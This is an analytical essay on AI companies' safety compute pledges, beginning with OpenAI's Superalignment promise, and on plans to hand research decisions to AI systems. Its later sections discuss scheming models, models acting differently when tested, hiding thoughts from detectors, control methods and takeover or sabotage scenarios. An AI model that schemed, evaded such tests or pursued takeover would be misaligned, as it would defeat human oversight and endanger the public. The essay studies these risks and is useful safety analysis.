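OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, run it on vast amounts of compute and use it to align superintelligence in steps. The team would train this researcher on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help assess its answers. The team would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could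 detect them. OpenAI gave itself four years and said that success had to include evidence that convinced other researchers.

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would merge the team into its broader research. By August, eight more researchers named by Fortune (2024) had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

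*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, all of whom said it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's chips came out of the ordinary company budget, which leaders revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, a problem that Anthropic's agents took up in 2026. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

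OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and his sources were anonymous. They agreed on the amount, but five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and the staff rebelled, while another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Tech Brew relays a later report by The New Yorker that the team got only around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OODA Loop summarises another press account in which a team member says that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. The three reports may share sources, so they are weaker evidence than three independent reports would be.

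OpenAI presented the reorganisation as a way to avoid isolating its alignment researchers, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. That is a reasonable aim, since researchers who work next to the people training models are more likely to get their methods used. But the reorganisation also made the promise harder to check, because it is much less clear which chips belong to alignment researchers once they share a budget with everyone else.

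### What the promise left open

Even with perfect records, people could have disagreed about whether OpenAI kept its promise, because the announcement describes the 20% in two ways. It first promises the 20% "to this effort", which sounds like the new team. Later it promises the same 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence and says that many teams should contribute. Under the second wording, OpenAI could count compute that Sutskever and Leike's team never received.

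It was also unclear what the 20% was a percentage of. "Secured to date" seems to mean as of July 2023, but the announcement doesn't say whether that included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The South China Morning Post described the base as the compute that OpenAI had secured over the next four years, which could be a much larger amount. The schedule was unclear as well. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

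Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023 and that number then grew 3.3-fold a year, the estimate mentioned earlier for growth in the world's AI computing capacity. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| What the promise means | Chips for alignment in year 1 | Chips for alignment in year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
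| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 719 | 1,023 |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise gives alignment about fifty times as much compute as the least generous. A fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023 would be less than 0.6% of its chips by the fourth year. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team, because the four years don't end until July 2027.

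The announcement named no auditor, set no dates for reporting progress and gave nobody the power to overrule a refusal. Outsiders had to rely on employees, who had good reasons to keep quiet. According to Kahn, people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that allowed the company to take back their equity if they criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never tried to take back equity and was changing the agreements.

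### What the developers say now

None of the three leading developers appears to have made a new promise of this kind. The closest thing to a published share is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute in a sample week. That estimate does not commit Anthropic to any future share.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now uses safety cases itself and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may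 oversee them. The company has also paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Reviews like these could move compute to safety even if no fixed share is reserved for it, because a team that can't produce the evidence can't release its model. The amount of compute moved depends on how strict the reviewers are.

More recently, OpenAI published a 20% figure for monitoring, not research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the company's estimate of how much extra compute it needs to monitor its models. If monitoring needs 20 extra chips for every 100 doing the monitored work, it takes a sixth of the total. A company that had promised "20% for safety" could meet most of that promise for those workloads without running any new experiments.

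Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, says that no incident caused the delay and that the company will extend it if progress on safety or security falls short. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 are to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Extra researchers may help more than extra chips if the shortage is of people who can judge results.

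Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research to improve later models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety work is exempt, but the site mostly reposts other people's material, so the exemption needs confirmation from a better source. If the report is right, safety teams would get about two weeks alone with each new model, half the month that Jan proposed. They might not get more chips.

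Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead.

Google DeepMind's published plan dates from April 2025, so it may no longer reflect what the company intends. The forum post *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* describes it as the best plan from any leading developer, but lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. The plan relies on AI systems to help align later ones, so one condition is that Google will devote enough of its compute to speeding up alignment research when it could use that compute more profitably.

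OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) lists the accord's main steps: internal controls during training, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee. A company could take all four steps without giving safety research any more compute.

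### How compute gets divided when nobody decides

Without a rule, a company divides its compute through many small decisions. Say the developer with 1,000 chips has 50 to spare next quarter. A product team wants them for a coding agent that has already attracted three large customers. A safety team wants them to test whether a lie detector that works on small models also works on large ones. The product team can estimate the revenue and will have results in two weeks. The safety team may find that the detector fails, which would be useful to know but would not look like much of a success. The manager gives the chips to the product team. If she made the same sensible choice every quarter, safety's share would stay at 5% without anyone having decided that it should.

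It also helps if leaders already recognise the problem. A customer can show them a coding agent that deleted the wrong files, but nobody can show them a scheming model that the company hasn't caught. When Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's criticism in 2024, they emphasised testing models under development much more than theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the Superalignment team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. It's a bad sign if a research programme's budget depends on one person's relationship with the chief executive.

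Better intentions wouldn't completely fix this, because leaders who can't measure how trustworthy a system is don't know how much safety research it needs. Redwood Research points out that AI systems deciding for them might have the same difficulty.

Rivalry makes these choices harder. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial". A delay of that length would use up half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A manager who expects rivals to put all their spare chips into capabilities will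 find it hard to use hers for anything else.

### What the market pays for

Some of these pressures help safety. A company that sells research agents loses customers if the agents claim to have finished work they haven't done, so it has a reason to fund tests for false claims. It may also have a reason to improve the agents' judgement, since a customer who asks for advice on a drug trial needs more than fluent writing. Safety research also needs agents that report their work accurately and have good judgement. One commenter on a post about safety teams suggests looking for safety measures that also make the main product more useful, such as catching jailbreaks.

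In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can reward caution directly. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press can have a similar effect. He accepts that competition also pushes companies to cut corners, and that his strategy works best for the leading company, whose success speeds up the whole field.

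His account is self-interested, but the events of 2026 give it some support. Two rival companies slowed their training, to their own disadvantage, before any law required it. But OpenAI's pause followed a series of security incidents, so the pressure may have come more from visible failures than from a general respect for caution.

That would also explain where the commercial argument is weakest. Customers pay for reliability they can observe, but much less for finding out whether a model behaves well only because it lacks the power to do anything else, since a customer who asks for a working program gets one either way. They can also tell in time whether an agent's advice on a drug trial was good, but may never learn whether its argument about a future system's safety was sound. Commercial research will probably give safety teams better tools and more honest agents, but those teams will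 still have to fund the work on scheming and on conceptual questions.

### Slipping into a handoff

Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to scale up their models too fast and to end up handing off research to AI without having decided to. If safety work falls behind, companies may see a stronger model as the quickest way to catch up, but building it leaves less time for tests.

Redwood Research would like developers to have plenty of time at each stage and to hold back further capabilities until something like a safety case supports them, but it thinks this is unlikely. It expects that refusing to defer to AI systems will become less competitive over time, and for a growing number of decisions.

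For instance, a company might start by having an engineer review every training run its agents propose, which adds two days to each run. When a rival drops its reviews, the company keeps them only for large runs, and later only for runs that the agents consider risky, so the agents decide which runs people review.

AI systems may also divide up the compute. If agents request hundreds of experiments a day, the company will probably use software to approve most of them. Suppose the software favours the kinds of project that have improved a score most often. Efficiency research would then be approved more often than work on scheming, and safety's share of compute could fall from 5% to 2% without anyone proposing a cut.

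### Ten people with little support

Some companies may be much less careful than the ones that have slowed down. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company in a hurry that claims to care about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Ten employees who do take it seriously have some freedom, because the company lets people get on with their work, but they have little influence. The company would fire them if that became easier than leaving them alone.

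The ten could gather evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, make it harder for a model to escape, or try to produce a model they would be most comfortable deferring to. Whatever they do has to use few resources and can't make anyone else's work harder, or their colleagues will undo it. Shlegeris therefore prefers control methods that keep the complicated parts inside the team. He thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

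Most of the people worried about catastrophe will work elsewhere, but they can still help the ten. If one careless company is far ahead, Shlegeris suggests that more responsible companies might concentrate on research that the leader could adopt, even if they then do less to make their own models safer. If several companies are about level, the ten should concentrate on stopping their own company from causing a catastrophe and leave research for general use to others. In either case, researchers can now develop methods that need few resources.

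Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's compute, which several commenters find far too optimistic. Ten people in a company with 1,000 researchers are 1% of the staff. One commenter who had argued for 3% thinks the ten could get more than their share by proposing things that also make sense for other reasons, such as monitoring how employees use the models. Another would lower the figure to 0.3%, because the team wouldn't do compute-heavy capabilities work and the company would value its projects less. In the example with 1,000 chips, where a safety agent and its experiment use five, a 3% share allows six experiments a day, 1% allows two, and 0.3% allows roughly one every two days.

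Another commenter thinks 3% is probably more than OpenAI promised Superalignment. The table above supports this on some readings. Three per cent of all the chips over the four years is 153 chip-years, almost twice as much as a fifth of the 2023 stock.

The more serious objection is that the ten could do almost nothing useful without disturbing other people's work. Even finding out what another team is running takes up that team's time. The commenter who raised this accepts, as a partial exception, that the ten could check records of how employees had used the models, which would disturb only a few people. Others point out that the company could keep information from the team, avoid hiring people like them or move its most advanced project to a small trusted group. Ten randomly chosen safety researchers would also probably achieve much less than ten who were good at office politics.

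The scenario is most useful for testing research plans. A safety method that requires a fifth of a company's chips and the cooperation of every engineer will probably go unused at the companies that need it most.

### What would make a commitment hold

A promise that avoided the problems of 2023 might commit a company to using at least 15% of its research compute each quarter, adjusted for chip speed, on projects that an outside panel accepts as safety research. The safety team would decide which of those projects to run. The company would publish the figures within a month, list the requests it refused, and make up any shortfall in the next quarter.

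The 15% is arbitrary. The other details matter more because each settles something OpenAI's pledge left open. Using current compute as the base makes the allocation for safety research grow with the company's total compute. Adjusting for speed prevents a company from meeting the target by counting old, slow chips the same as new ones. If safety research gets 200 of 1,000 chips, but those 200 run at a third of the speed of the rest, it has 20% of the chips but less than 8% of the computing power.

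Next, the company needs records of how it uses compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log all its compute use in chip-hours, along with details such as who ran each job, the chip type and the model. The company would weight the hours by chip type, sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else, and publish the totals. In their examples, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without pacing and 20% with it.

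Dean and Larsen don't think these logs alone could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With further measures, they believe auditors could still keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, an audit could confirm that capabilities research had fallen from 66% to 20%, but it could not confirm that a company had kept a smaller promise, such as raising safety from 6% to 10%.

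Someone from outside has to examine the logs. OpenAI already gives Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce access to some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including source code and training data, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks concern how models behave and whether the company's checks work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An audit of compute would be a new task, but much of the access it needs already exists. An auditor could pick 100 jobs of similar size that the company had labelled as safety research and read the code. If 30 were ordinary product work, and the company had reported that safety research used 15% of its compute, the real share would be about 10.5%.

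In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and explain how removals affect its conclusions. A compute auditor would need at least that much freedom, since a company could call almost any figure about its chips confidential.

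Finally, the company has to make the difficult decisions early, before they get harder. The Superalignment team had to compete for its chips every quarter, and again whenever it wanted more. If the safety team controls its share from the start, leaders who want those chips for other work have to argue for taking them away.

Companies may be reluctant to promise safety research a fixed share of compute before they know how much it will achieve. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules tested, the lab loses little by committing early unless safety work also advances capabilities. A promise should also specify where the compute will come from, because the source changes the effect in the model. Taking compute from capabilities research delays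 new systems and gives safety research more time, while taking it from customers leaves the dates unchanged but can still greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe. In one version, where that chance is 75% at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

A promise can also be tied to future model capabilities. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies give safety a quarter of their compute by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from a loose comparison with the cost of safety in nuclear plants. But an outside organisation calculates the index, which is an advantage over perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text that OpenAI would mainly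 rely on for shared limits. InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures. However, a company could use a model internally for months before anyone else scored it on the index, so the promise would have to cover unreleased models too.

None of this stops a company from changing its mind, as Anthropic did about pausing. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk. He wants Congress to require testing and to allow training to be blocked when capabilities pass certain limits and safeguards have not kept up. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* think even this is too weak, and one congressman wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

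Until there is such a law, companies could make their promises conditional on one another. Each might give safety 15% as long as its main rivals did the same, so that none fell behind by keeping its promise. OpenAI's proposal for shared standards has a similar purpose, but InfoCom notes that it leaves enforcement undecided. With conditional promises, any company that wanted to stop could claim that a rival had stopped first. To prevent this, the rivals would need to open their accounts to the same auditor and agree in advance to accept its findings.

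## When should AI systems take over the decisions as well?

Promises and audits matter while people still decide how a company uses its compute. Redwood Research argues that if AI progress is very fast and nobody can slow it down, people should deliberately make a full handoff to AI systems fairly early, giving them those decisions too.

### The case for an early handoff

The argument for handing over decisions starts with speed. If the agents work 30 times as fast as people, a committee that meets weekly to approve their plans would find about seven months' worth of work waiting each time. A company could make its agents wait for approval, but a rival that didn't would soon overtake it. Once the systems were capable enough, the company also couldn't contain them, so requiring its approval would offer little protection against a system that tried to get around it.

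If people hand over the decisions, Redwood would give them to AI systems only slightly more capable than safety research and strategy require, mainly because weaker systems are less likely to scheme. People can also supervise weaker systems more easily during training, which makes it easier to get honest effort on work that nobody can check. A weaker model is also less dangerous if someone steals it or uses it to seize power.

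A smarter system would finish the safety work sooner, but it may not save much time if human preparation takes up most of the schedule. Suppose people need 90 days to prepare the handoff, after which the systems have work that would take people 1,000 days. Systems that work 20 times as fast as people would finish everything in 140 days, and systems that work 500 times as fast would finish in 92. Being 25 times faster saves only about a third of the total, and the developer has to trust a system that is more likely to deceive it. The first systems could also decide whether to build the smarter one, after studying the question for much longer than people could.

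The argument holds only if there is a level of capability at which a system can take over the decisions but isn't yet far beyond people in dangerous ways. Such a level may not exist, because good strategic decisions might require learning from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. A system that could do this, and could also train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. Redwood guesses that systems can make up for slower learning with more data and other advantages, but it isn't confident, and it says handing off would look much less attractive if this guess were wrong.

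All of this advice is for developers in a hurry. Redwood says that a rushed handoff would be hugely risky and that more time for safety work would be far better.

### The basin of good deference

The first systems needn't be perfect if they can make their successors better. Redwood says that systems are in a "basin of good deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems they build are more so. Systems that fall just short of this could build successors that are worse than they are.

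For example, a system might notice that it is too confident about theoretical arguments. It delays building a more capable successor until it has found and applied a way to train for better calibration. The successor then catches a subtler fault that the first system missed. A system outside the basin might not notice its overconfidence, or might build the successor first and plan to fix the problem later. Its successor would be just as overconfident and harder to correct.

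The idea extends an older one about corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. A corrigible system would help people keep its successors corrigible. Redwood wants the systems to follow the orders of some group of people, be honest with that group, and protect it from manipulation, including by later AI systems. People would therefore keep the authority to decide long-run questions, such as how to govern the world, even after they stopped running the research. But corrigibility isn't enough, because an obedient system with poor judgement could still build a dangerous successor by mistake.

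It is unclear how good the first AI systems to take over decisions need to be. Redwood suggests that they should match the best human experts in safety research and judgement, try about as hard as those experts would, and keep this up through the equivalent of decades of work. Redwood suspects that most of the difficulty lies in getting systems to match experts safely for about a month, because those systems could then work on extending the period themselves.

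Safety experts disagree strongly about what to do, which might suggest that AI systems need better judgement than theirs. Redwood replies that a system with the judgement of any one of several researchers would probably be good enough, despite the large disagreements between them. Worse judgement within the range of reasonable experts might make the work five times slower, but it needn't cause a disaster. This is reassuring only if there is time to spare, because a company with a three-month lead would lose it if a month's work took five months.

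Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, though it says the situation is unclear. It worries more that the basin may be very hard to reach. If there were no basin, people could still hand over other tasks, but not making later systems trustworthy, so they would need a different long-term plan. If the systems fell short in only one respect, such as strategy, people could keep making those decisions until later systems were ready, provided people could keep up.

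### What the 90% leaves out

Redwood's estimate of a more than 90% chance of success, with perhaps a month of lead time, applies only after a good start. Redwood mostly assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately. It also assumes that nobody has poisoned the training data or found a way to hijack the systems, and that the systems don't act differently when they can tell they are being tested.

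These are large assumptions. Redwood itself thinks that most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead time comes from scheming. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first systems aren't scheming and, if they aren't, a 70% chance that they are good enough in other ways. If the developer hands off regardless, a 90% chance of success after a good start becomes about 38% overall. The 60% and 70% are invented, but they show that the 90% alone is a poor guide to whether a developer should go ahead.

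The month of lead time is less limiting than it seems, because the systems could use it to gain more time. They could negotiate with rivals, press governments for regulation, or give away safety methods so that other companies become less dangerous. Redwood also mentions sabotaging foreign adversaries, which could provoke a conflict.

### Testing whether a system is ready

Redwood would judge whether a system is ready mainly by testing how it behaves, and describes several kinds of behavioural test.

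| Test | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research in another field | The system works on a problem in string theory without having seen the solution | Hard to set up, and less like making strategic decisions |
| Real safety work | The system runs small projects, then larger ones | People may be unable to judge the hardest work |
| Interviews and exams | The system explains what it would do in an unusual situation | The system can easily tell that it is in a test |
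| Traps | The system gets an easy chance to cheat | Works only for some kinds of misalignment |

Tests can cover a lot of work. Suppose the developer plans to give the systems five months after the handoff, running at 50 times human speed. A one-month trial would cover about four years of work at human speed, and the period after the handoff would be only five times longer. But the results can be hard to grade. Experts might need years to check a long conceptual argument. Some tasks, such as training a more capable successor, are also too dangerous for a trial.

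The developer therefore has to predict how the systems will behave on work it can't check, based on how they behave on work it can. Redwood suggests studying this inference directly. For example, a developer could train one model with reviewers who spend an hour on each answer and another with reviewers who spend ten hours. Experts would then spend a hundred hours judging each model on harder tasks. If the two models do about equally well, the limits of human review may not matter much. If the model trained with one-hour reviews does much worse, the developer should expect trouble on tasks that would take reviewers a thousand hours.

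Behaviour could still change after the handoff. Hundreds of thousands of copies working together for months might develop strange shared beliefs, or stop listening to evidence against them, in ways that a smaller trial wouldn't reveal. Redwood assumes that if scheming, hijacking and poisoned data aren't a problem, ordinary changes in circumstances are unlikely to make good tests badly misleading. It expects the tests to help developers improve their systems but not to provide high assurance. Doing all the testing in a few months would probably be "a huge mess", because much of the work depends on human judgement.

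After the handoff, the systems would keep checking how the work was going and could bring people back in. This is a useful safeguard against mistakes the systems can recognise, but it relies on their judgement, and the tests were supposed to establish whether that judgement was sound.

### The roadmap's four phases

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap turns this argument into a plan for a careful company with a short lead. Greenblatt also co-wrote the Redwood analysis, so the roadmap's agreement with it isn't independent support.

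| Phase | When it ends | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | AI has sped up research labour about threefold | Develops safety methods while its systems are still too weak to be a major danger |
| Mitigation and elicitation | The pause begins | Contains systems that might be scheming and gets as much safety work out of them as it can |
| Pause | The company hands off | Stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on making the systems fit for handoff |
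| After the handoff | No fixed end | Leaves the strategy to AI systems, with some of the lead still unspent |

The pause begins when a model's general abilities would be enough for a handoff if the model were also aligned and the company improved a few narrow skills. Greenblatt and Larsen call this threshold "Min-H". The pause comes before the handoff because a model can reach Min-H and still be completely untrustworthy. It is also hard to predict when a model will reach Min-H. Larsen's rough 80% range for how much AI will have sped up AI research by then is 5 to 100 times.

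The case for waiting until then is much the same as for using safety compute late, because better agents get more research done each month. But waiting also means running increasingly capable systems before the pause, with the risk that a scheming model might secretly build its own aims into the next model.

Greenblatt and Larsen would consider pausing earlier in some cases. A company with a large lead can stop early and still have enough time at the threshold. Another natural place to stop is when the company can no longer control its systems, though they think a company with a short lead would probably reduce the total risk by accepting some danger and saving its time for later. Poor security can also favour slowing down early. If the main rival progresses mostly by stealing the company's models and algorithms, it will slow down too, so the company loses little of its lead.

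In other cases, they would go past the threshold before handing off. That could make sense if the company had very reliable ways to prevent scheming in stronger models, or if stronger agents could do much more useful research while people kept them under control. They doubt that stronger agents would do much more under human control, because those agents would spend more time waiting for reviewers. A safety team whose leaders refuse to stop might have to work past the threshold.

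If the company catches a model scheming, Greenblatt and Larsen want it to tell the public, reconsider how it uses the model and press for an international slowdown. It should also keep records good enough to convince people who suspect it staged the incident. But they think governments might still do nothing, so the company has to be ready to keep using models that are probably scheming.

After the handoff, the AI systems still have to stop anyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. They might find an alignment method so cheap that rivals adopt it, stay ahead of every competitor, or help bring in regulation. The roadmap's last option is to sabotage competitors, and in one version the leading company takes over the world. People who fear an AI takeover might not feel much safer with a plan that could end in a takeover by a company.

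Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, even under their plan. This warning and the estimate of over 90% can both be right if most of the danger is in failing to get a good start.

### Passing the buck

Clymer made a similar proposal in 2025, which he called "passing the buck" to AI. People would make the first generation of AI researchers trustworthy, and each generation would then be responsible for the next.

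Clymer imagines a model that faithfully imitates a top researcher doing three months of work. Many copies of it build and check a model that can do six months of work, which helps build one that can do twelve. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. People couldn't control the last model, but they would have reason to trust it if each model had been right to trust the next. Because each step is small, Clymer thinks the main danger is a model that behaves well until it is responsible for building its successor. He considers preventing this the main problem that people have to solve themselves.

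The chain of models is a more concrete version of the basin, but it deals less with what might happen outside the company in the meantime. In Redwood's account, the systems also have to watch rivals, handle other threats and decide when to become more capable, all under time pressure.

One critic of the chain argued that some work can't be divided up. If each insight depends on the last, ten people with three months each can't do what one person does in six months. The critic also argued that combining individually safe parts doesn't necessarily produce a safe whole. Clymer replied that the chain was only an illustration. He expects developers to train the first smarter agents mostly on tasks with known answers, and expects those agents to find better methods later. The critic then asked why good performance on such tasks should carry over to alignment arguments that people can't judge. Clymer's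 proposal therefore depends on the same inference as Redwood's tests, from work people can check to work they can't.

Critics also asked what a developer should do when it catches a model scheming. Training the model not to have suspicious thoughts may teach it to hide them. One commenter suggested using the detector only to reject a model, then training a new one by a different method. This is safer because the model never learns directly from the detector. But if every method produces a schemer and the detector misses one in twenty, there is a 64% chance that at least one schemer will pass in twenty attempts. The developer therefore needs to count the models it has rejected, and it needs a reason besides the passed test to expect the new method to work.

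### Errors, judgement and the pressure to continue

Small errors could also build up from one generation to the next. If each of Clymer's seven steps has a 95% chance of preserving trustworthiness, the whole chain has a 70% chance. At 99% per step, it has a 93% chance. These figures assume that no generation repairs an earlier one's faults, though the hope behind the basin is that later generations will. Clymer suggests using varied models, so that they break in different ways and can fix one another. This helps much less if every model has the same fault, as with research papers that share an assumption.

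AI systems might also become skilled at research before they have the judgement to direct it. They could then make a catastrophic mistake, such as raising capabilities before alignment is ready. The developer can train the systems' judgement before the handoff, keep people in charge of strategy for longer, or tell the systems to be very cautious about building successors, but all of these take time. Redwood also accepts that the systems may sometimes reduce overall risk by raising capabilities past the point where anyone can be confident of alignment, for example to stop a more dangerous rival. Systems with weak judgement would be especially likely to get that decision wrong.

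Even excellent judgement from an AI system is no use if the company ignores it. Redwood points out that an honest system might tell staff that their company had been reckless, which would give the company a reason to train the honesty out of it. Leaders might also refuse advice to slow down. Redwood imagines leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, than a 20% chance with no takeover risk. And because a handoff sounds scarier than training a stronger model, a company may deny that it is handing off work. It could then leave commercial work to AI systems without making them good enough at the safety work that matters most.

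A handoff plan might also weaken the case for stopping. A company could use the plan to show that it knows what it is doing, and leave out its warning that a takeover is the most likely outcome. Governments might be less willing to support a slowdown if they believed that AI systems would soon manage the danger.

The best reply is that companies can drift into a handoff without a plan, and that a plan at least requires tests, which might show that the systems aren't ready. Redwood wants people to be able to make a clear case about the risk if that happens. But it also says that the standard for a handoff depends on the alternatives, and that as time runs out, it could make sense to hand off to systems that are probably scheming, as a desperate last resort. In that case, a failed test wouldn't stop the handoff unless someone could also stop the company's rivals.

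### Alternatives to handing off

A long pause would give people more time to make that decision. Rodriguez and Cox write that the slowdown recommended in *AI 2040* would start holding AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that huge numbers of these systems would work on alignment and try to develop successors that people can understand better or even prove safe. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Asked what he expects to happen, he said, "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time."

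This plan would probably still end in a handoff. One of its authors says that people should mostly be handing off to AI systems by the end of the *AI 2040* scenario. But many people would first have spent years working with systems of roughly human ability, which would provide far better evidence than a few months of rushed tests.

Other people want an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence until it is safe, which might take decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that *AI 2040* presents superintelligence as something people can delay but can't prevent. Critics of a long halt say that it has no exit plan and that progress could be dangerously fast when it ends. A supporter replies that the slowdown in *AI 2040* doesn't have a much better exit plan, and that a world able to halt AI on purpose could also choose to restart it slowly. A slow restart would be harder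 if chip factories kept expanding during the halt, because a later takeoff would have much more compute behind it. One commenter would therefore reduce the capacity of chip factories and ban research into more efficient chips.

People could also try to improve themselves. The roadmap's main candidate is whole brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain on a computer. An emulated researcher could work at the speed of an AI system, so people wouldn't have to rely on AI judgement for the hardest questions. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that emulation could take three to five years once fairly powerful AI systems are available, and might cost trillions of dollars. A company with less than a year's lead would have almost no chance of finishing in time, but it could be possible during a long pause. AI systems would have to do much of the research, so the developer would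 still need to prevent or contain scheming, but it wouldn't have to meet the much higher standard of building systems wise enough to run everything.

Finally, the leading company could stop building stronger models and let a rival overtake it, which the roadmap calls "self immolation". The company would put everything into safety research, offer the results to whoever took the lead, and show governments that it took the danger seriously enough to give up its position. The new leader might not use the research, though Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this is a convenient belief for a company. They think a chief executive would be very unlikely to agree to this, but find it quite plausible that people will later see it as the obviously right choice.

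Letting a rival go first can make sense even if the rival is less careful. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* gives an example in which one company has a 10% chance of building an aligned system and its rival has a 4% chance. Because luck plays a large part in whether a system turns out well, testing the first company's system could lower its chance below 4% in more than half of cases.

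Suppose a bad test result comes up 60% of the time and leaves a 1% chance that the system is aligned, while a good result raises the chance to 23.5%. If the company always goes ahead, it succeeds 10% of the time. If it steps aside for the other company after a bad result, the chance that one of the two succeeds rises to 11.8%. That is still terrible, and stopping both companies would be much better. But if nobody can stop them, an agreement to use whichever system tests better would help a little, provided both companies can trust the tests and are willing to let the other's system be used.
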